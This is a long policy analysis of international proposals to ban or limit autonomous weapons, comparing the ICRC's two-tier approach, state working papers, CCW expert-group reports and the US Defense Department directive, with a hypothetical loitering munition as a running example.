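On 12 May 2021, while the GGE was still trying to agree on recommendations, the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding law to ban certain autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. Several governments proposed something similar over the next two years, but they disagreed about which weapons to ban, and some of their bans would hardly have affected any army.

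### The ICRC's bans and limits

The first ban covers weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a later legal paper from the ICRC, gives the reasoning. IHL already prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and a user who does not know what will trigger a strike in effect cannot direct the weapon at one. The main examples are software that keeps learning after launch and swarms whose combined behaviour nobody can predict.

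The ban would probably allow the design of the hypothetical loitering munition, which hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, if its software does not change and engineers have measured its errors. But the ban also covers how an army uses a weapon. If the engineers tested the munition only over summer fields, a commander could not launch it over snow, because nobody could predict what it would identify as a tank.

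The second ban covers weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The commander could no longer give the munition the target profile of a person on foot, meaning a pattern, such as a shape or heat signature, that triggers a strike. The 2026 paper applies the ban to weapons that attack humans "directly", so it does not protect a tank's crew when the tank is the target.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended four kinds of limit.

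States could limit these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out objects that are military only while they are used for military purposes, such as a hotel housing troops or civilian trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The ICRC warns that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger such a weapon.

The ICRC gives no figures for its limits on duration, area and scale. Its test is whether the commander can judge at launch if every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and until the flight ends, would be lawful. Suppose a munition would scan 60 civilian vehicles during its full search and mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. If it meets no tank first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 6%. If the commander limits the search to 2 square kilometres and 15 minutes, and traffic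 is evenly spread, the munition scans fewer than one civilian vehicle on average and the risk falls below 0.1%. Using more munitions raises the expected harm: fifty on full searches of similar areas would hit about three civilian vehicles in total.

States could allow these weapons only in settings where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Of the proposed limits, this would restrict commanders most. A commander could use them against a column on empty steppe, but not on a main road shared with civilian traffic or in a town, however little civilian harm he expected. This limit is much stricter than the proportionality rule, which forbids only excessive civilian harm.

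**Supervision.** A person must be able to watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time, so the commander could not send the munition out of radio range or into heavy jamming, which is where armies most want autonomy. The 2026 paper adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". A munition that destroys itself when it loses its link would comply on a generous reading, but a strict reading would still require a supervisor up to that moment.

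In 2021 the ICRC gave several of these limits only as examples, introduced by "such as", which left states a good deal of choice. By 2026 it wrote that a new instrument "must" contain them. It argues that the limits match what armies already do, since most autonomous weapons in service attack objects, operate away from civilians and have a human supervisor. But it also reports in the same paper that armies are moving towards offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets, so this argument weakens the longer states wait.

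### Targeting people

A soldier can cease to be a lawful target within seconds, while a tank normally remains one from the weapon's launch to its impact. IHL forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or are defenceless because of wounds. There is no single agreed way for soldiers to surrender, and governments disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that treat it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

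It is even harder to tell when a civilian may lawfully be attacked, because the answer can depend on intent. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for himself but is a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, although a camera would record the same act in both cases.

The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that an army using them in large numbers might be guilty of denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

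A gunner shelling a trench 20 kilometres away cannot see raised hands either, and shelling a trench is normally lawful. But the gunner, or an observer, picks that trench at that moment because of what they know about it, while the munition's operator does not know whom it will meet an hour later. This difference shrinks if the munition searches a single trench for five minutes. The argument from surrender therefore supports very tight limits, but it supports a complete ban only if munitions remain poor at recognising surrender or armies cannot be trusted to keep to the limits. The ICRC has a precedent for doubting that limits are enough, because states first restricted anti-personnel mines and many then decided that restrictions were insufficient.

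The argument from dignity applies however well the software works. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre, summarises humanitarian agencies' ethical case as the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. In a statement published by the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, Ambassador Evan Garcia spoke of machines "reducing humans to mere data sets". On this view, killing someone is so grave that another person must have considered it, so a strike triggered by a sensor match wrongs even a soldier who was a lawful target and had no intention of surrendering.

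Sceptics answer that war has long killed people whom nobody considered individually. IHL lets armies attack combatants because of their status, and soldiers killed in a shelled trench are anonymous too. A defender of the argument from dignity can reply that a person at least decided to shell the trench, and that many states have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill without such a decision. But those states banned mines mainly because of the harm to civilians. The argument would also justify a broader ban than the one it is used to support, since a tank crew killed by the munition dies by a sensor match as well. Someone who accepts the argument in full should therefore object to most autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles, and the ICRC does not.

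In 2021 the ICRC listed ethics first among its reasons for this ban. Its 2026 paper bases the ban on law alone. This probably makes the ban easier for military lawyers to accept, but it also exposes the ban to the objection that better software could one day recognise a surrender.

### "Meaningful human control"

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes control that exists in name only, as when an operator presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could support it before they agreed on what it required.

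Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) proposes a two-part treaty definition of human control. The first part is the "threshold" of human judgement and intervention necessary to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability in decisions about using a weapon. The second is the operators' ability to supervise the weapon, intervene, and abort its operation. According to SIPRI, the mostly Latin American group behind the draft began with six states in 2021 and had 13 by the end of that year.

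The second part is testable, because an engineer can check whether an abort command reaches the munition. The first part is nearly circular, because it requires as much judgement as is necessary, and governments disagree about how much that is. If the commander studied the area carefully and then launched the munition to operate for two hours, lawyers could argue either way about whether he had exercised enough judgement.

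Pakistan's wording, "human control over the decision to use force", sounds stricter but is undefined. France, Germany and five other European states wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Their ban would not cover the munition when an officer launches it on a colonel's orders, because that officer is inside a chain of command.

### What governments proposed

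Alisha Anand and Ioana Puscas compared most of these papers for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). They found that the two-tier approach was gaining widespread support, but that states differed over the form the rules should take. The proposals differed at least as much in content. The table's entry for the European paper comes from their comparison, and the other entries come from the proposals themselves.

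| | What it bans | Attacks on people | Activities the ban covers | Limits on other autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Weapons with unpredictable effects; weapons that target people | Banned | Design and use | Target type, duration, area, scale, setting, supervision |
| Argentina and others, 2022 | Weapons outside meaningful human control that also violate IHL or public conscience | No separate ban | Development, production, possession, acquisition, deployment, transfer and use | Human control throughout the life cycle, including deactivation |
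| Finland and others, 2022 | Weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | No separate ban | Development and use | Regulation, with further work at national level |
| Pakistan, 2023 | Weapons without human control over the decision to use force, with unpredictable effects, or unable to comply with IHL | Excluded indirectly, because only objects may be targets | Development, deployment and use | Target type, duration, area, scale, setting, interruption by a human |
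| China, 2022 | Weapons with all of five characteristics | No separate ban | Not specified | Measures that each country chooses |

*Draft Protocol VI* bans the widest range of activities. A state that accepted it could not build a prohibited munition for export or sell off old stock. Neither the ICRC's wording nor Pakistan's ban mentions transfer, which may leave a loophole for dealers in finished weapons. This matters more for cheap munitions than for warships.

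The draft is weaker on what it prohibits. It bans a weapon if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. The "and" may have been meant as "or", but taken literally it requires both conditions, so the ban would not cover a weapon that nobody controls if its use complied with those principles and dictates. The same article also requires states to keep meaningful human control over every weapon with autonomy, which closes most of this gap.

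The draft also does not ban targeting people. According to Human Rights Watch, ten states asked for such a ban in 2021, and most of them later sponsored the draft. It prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants who are out of the fight, but a weapon that can might lawfully be used to search for and attack soldiers. The draft does not limit the area or duration of a search. Much of the rest is operational: legal reviews that cover self-learning, safeguards against hacking, a register of autonomous weapons and annual reports on compliance.

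Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) comes closest to the ICRC's limits on use. It would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against targets that are military objectives by nature and only where there are no civilians, and no weapon could change its targeting parameters without a person's explicit approval. Pakistan wants the normative framework to be a CCW protocol and the operational framework to carry it out through international and national measures. It considers national weapons reviews "useful but not sufficient" because other states cannot verify them.

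The European paper, Finland and others' *Working paper* (2022), proposed much less. Anand and Puscas report that it described weapons incapable of lawful use as already prohibited de facto, but they still count it among the calls for new law. Probably no army wants a weapon outside its own chain of command, so the proposal's effect would depend on how states regulated the second tier. France also seems to have been flexible in 2022 about the form of any new rules. Reaching Critical Will reports that it backed a two-tier approach with Germany but also supported an American-led proposal and thought states could adopt a code of conduct that year. The Philippines objected that the American-led paper had no consensus behind it.

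### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed a legal ban modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. To count as an "unacceptable" weapon, a system would need all five of the following:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to stop it once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
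- learning that expands its functions beyond human expectations

The hypothetical munition carries enough explosive to meet the first condition. It may meet the second, depending on whether the operator's choice of search area counts as part of the task, and it meets the third if it has no abort link. It does not meet the fourth, because it searches only for armoured vehicles, or the fifth, because its software does not learn in flight, so China's ban would not cover it. A weapon that meets the fourth condition is already illegal under IHL, so the ban would add almost nothing to the law on use.

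The munition does not fit China's "acceptable" category either. Acceptable weapons are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time, but no one can suspend a munition without a communications link. Most of the weapons that worry the ICRC fit neither category.

China justifies such a narrow ban by arguing that autonomy in some parts of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could damage legitimate defence. It also called for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so the list was a starting point. According to Reaching Critical Will, Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality would allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, makes the related point that lethality describes a weapon's effect rather than how it works.

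### Objections and replies

Some governments say that new bans are unnecessary because IHL already forbids the unlawful uses, and some have based their own programmes on that claim. The objection succeeds against China's proposed ban and most of the European one. It is much weaker against the ICRC's proposed limits on setting and targets, because IHL does not forbid every attack near civilians or every attack on a requisitioned lorry. According to Human Rights Watch, Austria replied in 2021 that states disagree about what the law requires, so only "clear legally binding rules" would remove the ambiguity. Chile and Mexico went further and argued, according to Anand and Puscas, that the law's basic rules date from a time when people made value judgements at the moment they used force.

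The ICRC derives most of its limits from existing law, which raises the question of why a treaty is needed. Where the limits go further, armies would have to give up attacks that are lawful today. The ICRC responds that developers and commanders need clear limits now, before practice weakens the protection that IHL gives. Some of the limits do appear to go beyond existing law, above all the exclusion of areas with civilians.

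A second objection is that precise weapons may spare civilians. China wrote that military AI should help to reduce casualties and protect civilians, and a munition that hits one tank may well do less damage than a barrage aimed at the same tank. The ICRC distinguishes how reliably a weapon selects its target from how accurately it strikes that target. A munition can accurately hit the wrong truck. But the objection still has some force in towns. If a treaty forbade the munition there and the commander used unguided artillery instead, more civilians might die. Supporters of the limit can reply that he would still be required to take precautions and could use a guided weapon aimed by a person, though only if he had one and its link to the operator held.

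Defining the banned weapons is a more practical problem. When the ICRC published its position, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what counts as "unpredictable". He was right, because all recognition software makes some errors nobody foresaw. The rule therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means, and no proposal gives it a number. Stop Killer Robots would keep a broad description for now and leave the definition to treaty negotiations. This avoids excluding weapons too early, but it means states would commit to talks without knowing exactly what the treaty will cover.

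The bans would also be hard to verify. Pakistan calls verification a key ingredient of binding rules, but its list of elements includes no inspections, only oversight of suspected violations through measures that states have yet to devise. *Draft Protocol VI* relies on states' own annual reports. A ban on targeting people would be hard to check because an investigator who finds a dead soldier and drone fragments cannot easily tell whether a pilot chose him. It still looks easier to check than a ban on unpredictable software, because the victims are visible. Launch records would provide better evidence of whether an army obeyed limits on area and duration, if the army keeps them and lets someone see them.

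### The major powers and the positions by November 2026

The remaining objection is that the states with the most advanced weapons will not join. In 2023 Reaching Critical Will expected most states to call for negotiations on a protocol and "a handful of heavily militarised states" to refuse. Supporters reply that a treaty can influence states that never join, and can bind the many countries that will buy such munitions rather than design them. The objection is still serious because some supporters may need the major powers to join. Pakistan warned that without rules, states would have to defend themselves with whatever capabilities they had. A treaty that Pakistan's adversaries ignored would leave it with much the same problem. China's proposal shows that bringing in a major power can mean accepting a weak ban, since the one it offered would have restricted China little.

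In May 2023 the GGE itself adopted a non-binding two-part structure of prohibitions and limitations. The ICRC (2023) said it could form the basis for new rules, which states would need to make more specific and practical. The group's next mandate led to the rolling text, a draft of possible elements that the chair revised from 2024 to 2026 as delegations commented. The number of European sponsors grew from seven to eleven, and in 2025 they submitted a paper on the "human element", which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

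Supporters of the rival proposals moved closer to agreement on this draft. In November 2025, France, Germany, Pakistan and many of the Latin American states jointly backed the rolling text in Brazil and others' *Working paper* (2025). Argentina and the Philippines, both early sponsors of *Draft Protocol VI*, did not join them. China submitted a separate paper that supported work on LAWS within the CCW.

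The ban on targeting people was the main proposal set aside in this convergence. In September 2025 Stop Killer Robots listed it among the issues that the rolling text did not fully consider, and wanted states to take it up once they were negotiating a treaty. Waiting until then was sensible if negotiations were going to follow. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol at the November conference, and to consider a procedural route if consensus failed.

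In the March 2026 paper, the ICRC kept its proposed bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. On 18 November, during the review conference, it warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in its 2021 position (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Six days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026). Russia and the United States, which had opposed binding rules in Geneva that month, are both permanent members of the council.

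## Proposals built on existing law and good practice

Some governments that resisted a treaty proposed instead that states spell out what existing IHL requires of anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, and then agree on procedures that help armed forces comply. The United States, Russia and India all start from existing law, but they disagree about how much states should write down, and Russia wants very little.

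### The good practices of 2022

*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a joint paper by the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Australia and Canada, contains the most detailed list of procedures. It mainly covers weapons whose operator "does not identify a specific target or targets" before activation, such as the hypothetical loitering munition, whose operator sets only a search area. The table sorts the main measures by stage and separates what states "must" do from what the six states only recommended.

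| Stage | What states "must" do | Good practices |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Not design weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to make attacks for which the command would not be responsible | Limit targets, duration, area and scale, for instance through self-destruction; protect against hacking; reduce bias in the software |
| Review | Determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon; review significant modifications | Have reviewers understand the weapon's limits and planned uses, and advise on practical safeguards |
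| Testing | Develop certification for all likely or intended uses, "where feasible and appropriate" | Test rigorously in realistic conditions |
| Training | No separate requirement | Teach operators and commanders what the autonomy can and cannot do |
| Deployment | Obey distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Set rules of engagement; report and investigate possible violations |

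Most of the middle column restates existing law or earlier GGE conclusions. The limits on targets, duration, area and scale are much like the ICRC's, but the ICRC wanted to oblige states to set them, while the six states listed them among the measures that efforts to prevent unintended strikes "can include". An army that let the munition search a whole province for a day would have to justify this under IHL, but it would not exceed any limit in the paper.

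Some of the practices address operators' automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. An operator who has watched the software find fifty real tanks may well approve the fifty-first match, even if the screen shows a tractor. Training in how target recognition fails, and a display that makes doubtful matches obvious, could help regardless of the law on autonomy.

The six states asked for little on implementation. The CCW parties would "intend to" carry out the practices "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily. The paper was firmer on responsibility, stating that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act in which it uses such a weapon and that the conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so a government could not escape a claim by blaming the software.

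### The turn to prohibitions in 2023

In March 2023 the six states presented their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), subtitled "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, call it a revised version of the earlier paper. The two texts support this description, since the 2022 paper already had a section on prohibited weapons and Article 1 of the new draft repeats, with small changes, its three bans on designs. The new draft omits the 2022 paper's certification procedures and independent ethics reviews.

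The sponsors state in the preamble that they aim to clarify existing law. They do not explain the new format, but the timing suggests a reason. In July 2022 the CCW's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) had listed five options, including one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". The subtitle of the draft articles closely resembles this wording. In October the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), presented at the UN General Assembly, called for "principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". According to AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, 70 countries including the United States supported it.

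By then several rival proposals combined bans with limits, and a text with its own prohibitions looked like an alternative to them in a way that a list of good practices did not. The six states probably also saw little downside to writing such a text, since they held that IHL already contained the prohibitions.

The articles add no legal prohibitions, since Article 7 states that they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". If governments adopted them as policy, the main change would be that constraints apply earlier. IHL's prohibitions on weapons mostly concern their use, whereas Article 1 already applies during design.

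Even so, the three bans would stop few projects. One covers weapons designed to attack civilians, and no government would admit to designing such a weapon. The ban on excessive harm covers only weapons whose attacks would "invariably" cause it, so read literally it would not cover a weapon that did so nine times out of ten. The ban on attacks for which no commander or operator would be responsible resembles the European proposal on weapons outside a chain of command and would restrict armies just as little.

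A separate paragraph of Article 1, which could matter more, allows states to develop an autonomous weapon only if its users can anticipate and control its effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. This comes close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and it could rule out a munition that keeps learning in flight. The articles do not ban targeting soldiers and do not mention transfers.

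Articles 2 to 5 are more useful to a commander because they explain how to apply the existing rules. Anyone who relies on a weapon's autonomy must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the software should perform, what alternatives the user had and how urgent the situation was. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can therefore check less than a planner who has a day.

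The six states listed what a commander should consider when assessing proportionality: civilians in the area, the number of military targets there, the software's performance, the danger from each strike, the effect of precautions, and the military benefit. The number of military targets is easy to overlook. Suppose the area holds 200 civilian vehicles. The munition inspects every vehicle once, in random order, and attacks the first match. It mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank and recognises a real tank nine times in ten.

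| Tanks in the area | Chance that the munition hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 2% |
| 1 | about 10% |
| 0 | about 18% |

The software and the civilian traffic are the same in all three cases, but the risk rises because a munition that finds no tank keeps searching. If the tanks have left, a strike can bring no military benefit. The articles would have a commander consider this before launch, but they set no numerical threshold for cancelling it.

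Two provisions are more permissive. Article 3 lets commanders use an autonomous weapon to keep enemy forces out of a place that is itself a military objective. The article requires the weapon to stay reliably within that place but not to recognise targets reliably, although the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. Under Article 5, commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon when using one would be a feasible precaution. If such a weapon would endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage, existing law might count in favour of using it.

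The draft articles remained under consideration but attracted few new sponsors. Poland joined later in 2023. By 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's document list, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had also joined, bringing the total to eleven. All five new sponsors are European members of NATO.

The United States took the same approach outside the CCW with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding and covers military AI in general. Its measures include legal reviews, testing and training. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, many more than ever sponsored the draft articles, but Russia, China and India had not.

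### Russia and India

Russia agrees that IHL applies in full and concludes that states need to add almost nothing. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it saw no convincing reason for bans or for adapting IHL. It also called talks on "rules of behaviour" premature, which suggests that it objected to more than treaties. It opposed a universal procedure for legal reviews but accepted a voluntary exchange of good practice.

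Russia had also submitted a working paper to the GGE in March 2024 on its approach. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), which cites that paper, reduces the Russian position to two claims, that people remain accountable for the use of lethal force and that each state decides how to exercise that accountability. In September 2026, Russia told the other CCW parties that its position was unchanged. It said "specific forms and methods" of human control should be left to states, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

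The Russian Federation's submission lists much the same means of control as other proposals, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, realistic testing, and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. But it would let each state choose among them. It also counts greater reliability as a form of control, so a state could substitute better recognition software for closer supervision. The submission says that the weapon's control system should let a human operator "or the upper-level control system" intervene, and that upper-level system could be another computer.

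Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon even more narrowly, as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that operates without any involvement of an operator. A loitering munition carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack, so it is arguably ordnance, and rules based on this definition might not apply to it.

India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) accepts more regulation than Russia does. India would prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate how armies use the rest. Each country would implement the regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Fail-safe mechanisms, certification and training would be voluntary.

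India also wanted to regulate only weapons designed for use against people, because it sees leaving life-and-death decisions to machines as the main legal and ethical problem. This argument from dignity usually leads to stricter rules for such weapons, but India uses it to exempt all others. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and still limit those that target tanks, whereas India's framework would not cover a munition designed only to attack armoured vehicles. India would also exclude weapons already in service if an operator approves or supervises their attacks.

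India places ultimate responsibility on the human user and says that the GGE should not prejudge discussions elsewhere about state responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the GGE's 2022 report. India took part in the 2022 session, where the group agreed by consensus that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts with these weapons.

### The GGE's reports of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 session left little time to bring the camps together. In July the CCW Group of Governmental Experts discussed ten working papers in plenary over two days and spent the rest of the week on its draft report. The group listed the options without choosing among them. Its main new conclusion was the sentence on state responsibility, which closely follows the good practices paper. The group added that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

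The CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on more in May 2023. Its *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023, French edition) rules out any use of autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with" IHL and sets out measures for all others. Control over autonomous weapons is "needed to uphold compliance with international law", in the English wording quoted by the ICRC. If necessary, states should limit the types of target, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation, and train operators. They must also determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon.

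Both camps could recognise their own ideas in this. Supporters of new rules got an explicit statement that control is needed, though without the word "human", and limits on use, in wording that came largely from the six states. The six had listed ways to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" targets as possible measures. The GGE went further and said that states should limit targets, but the qualification "if necessary" partly offset this change.

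The GGE's consensus text was weaker on predictability than the draft articles. The American-led group had written in those articles that states may develop only weapons whose effects their users can anticipate and control as the law requires. The need for consensus kept this condition out of the GGE's text, although even the United States had been willing to propose it. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* criticises the GGE for dismissing widespread demands to recognise the need for understandable and predictable systems.

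Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, reports that on the final Friday the meeting excluded observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence. Delegates finished early on Saturday.

Stop Killer Robots called the prohibition "a meaningless tautology", which is a fair description of the sentence on its own. The prohibition also has a practical gap, because it would not cover a weapon that can be used lawfully on empty steppe. The ICRC objected instead that such a narrow prohibition ignores the ethical concerns. It added that the group had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which left the scope of the group's conclusions unsettled.

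The campaign also said that the wording on limits arguably weakens existing law by letting states decide whether any limits are required. This argument is less convincing, because the same paragraph requires states to meet their IHL obligations throughout a weapon's life, so if the munition can comply only with a shorter search, its users must shorten the search. Still, each government judges for itself when a limit is necessary.

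### Whether shared procedures change what armies do

Critics of this approach say that nobody can enforce good practice and that restating the law adds nothing. SIPRI (2023) notes that nobody disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but that its interpretation remains in some respects "unclear or disputed". A restatement would therefore add something if states used it to agree on an interpretation.

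The draft articles settle some legal questions and leave others open. Under Article 3, an operator need not know at launch which tank a munition will hit, as long as the operator intends to strike potential targets that are military objectives. The article also requires "adequate reliability", but military lawyers could still disagree about what counts as adequate. The GGE's 2023 prohibition would not help them resolve either question.

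Even the United States does not think the existing rules are clear enough. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation said in September 2026 that how IHL applies still needed further elaboration. At the same meeting, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. That warning counts more against Russia's position than against the draft articles, because if every state chooses its own form of control, there are no shared procedures whose effect anyone could defend.

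The criticism about enforcement is correct, but it also applies to much binding law. States could not demand each other's test results under the 2022 paper. They cannot test each other's mines under the amended mine protocol either, even though it is a treaty with numerical standards. A treaty makes violations unlawful, but states still need a way to detect them.

Supporters can reply that an army's own procedures determine much of what it does. If officials may not buy an autonomous weapon without test results, the manufacturer has to run the tests, and a commander can then find out how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. The army's lawyers and procurement officers enforce the rule, so no foreign government has to. This argument is plausible for an army that wants to comply and gives those officials real authority. The rule offers less protection when a minister in a hurry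 can waive it.

There is little evidence that an international list would add to this. Many of the practices were already American policy, so adopting them would change little in the United States. They could change more in a country that buys cheap munitions and has never tested recognition software, but the draft articles' sponsors have mostly been wealthy states with established militaries. It is also unclear how much Protocol V's voluntary advice on duds has achieved.

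The war in Ukraine shows that technical safeguards achieve little when an army does not want to comply. Mako describes Russian drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control and can abort the attack until the end. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120% in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have weakened compliance with IHL, but his clearest example is a drone with a human pilot, which offers little evidence about autonomy. It does count against treating the ability to intervene as proof of lawful use. IHL already prohibited these attacks, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped them.

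In September 2026 the United States and India proposed that governments tell each other how they put the rules into practice. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegation said such voluntary exchanges would inform work on an instrument and build confidence. The exchanges could also supply some of the missing evidence if governments disclosed error rates from tests and the results of incident reviews. Under the terms the six states proposed in 2022, a government could withhold such information for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy.

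## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Much of what the United States recommends to other governments comes from Directive 3000.09, an order its Department of Defense first issued to its own staff in November 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

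The 2023 version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the GGE adopted its elements. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), and no replacement was publicly known by early December. The 2023 text therefore seems to stand, although the department could have finished a revision without publishing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

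### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The hypothetical loitering munition that searches for and attacks armoured vehicles fits this definition. It would still fit if an operator could watch the search and call off the strike, because the directive treats such "operator-supervised" weapons as a type of autonomous weapon.

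A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a munition to find any armoured vehicle has chosen only a class of targets, so the weapon is autonomous. If a scout drone has just filmed six tanks in a wood and the operator launches the same munition at those six, it counts as semi-autonomous, even if it locks on to a tank only after launch. The crew must follow procedures that maximise the chance that only those six tanks are in the sensor's view when it switches on.

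A weapon's category therefore depends on both what it can do and how the department intends to use it. Tan points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can act autonomously. For such a weapon, a software setting or a line in the manual may determine the category, and only one of the two categories leads to the strictest review.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The fibre-optic drones that Russian pilots have used to hunt civilians probably belong to the last group.

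The directive covers autonomy inside a weapon but excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It is therefore unclear how it applies to targeting software, such as a program at headquarters that sends target lists to the crews of ordinary guns. CSIS argues that the department should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

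### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the department revised it, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) that the directive does not require a "human in the loop". Officials and commentators often think it requires a person to approve every strike, which he calls a myth.

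The United States explained the word "appropriate" in a working paper for the GGE in August 2018. It called the term flexible because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In its view, people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and they need not control it by hand. A commander who studies the search area, sets its boundaries and launches a munition could meet this standard without seeing its target.

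This flexibility makes sense because a single fixed rule could not suit both a ship's crew under missile attack and a planner with time to spare. But the directive gives no example of too little judgement, and the department decides for itself what is appropriate. The definition of human control in *Draft Protocol VI* has much the same weakness, since it requires as much judgement as is necessary.

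The rule is also mainly about design. An operator can still launch a weapon without thinking, even if its design allows careful thought. Other paragraphs of the directive address this by requiring users to act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, and by requiring the armed services to certify that operators have been trained.

The directive similarly requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask an operator for further input. A munition that loses its radio link and drifts towards the edge of its search area must therefore stop its attack. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who wanted to search an entire province for a day would comply with this requirement as long as the munition stayed inside the province, whereas the ICRC's proposed limits would restrict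 what the commander may choose.

### Testing the munition

Before the munition reaches a unit, engineers must verify that its hardware and software were built to specification and validate that they do their job. The military must also test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These tests would include decoys, camouflage, jamming and hacking attempts, as well as tractors and fire engines. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and show that programmers can correct the recognition software quickly.

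Later software changes also need testing to make sure they have not weakened safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the conditions in which it is used. For example, if the army tested the munition in summer and wants to use it in snow, the army is supposed to request more tests.

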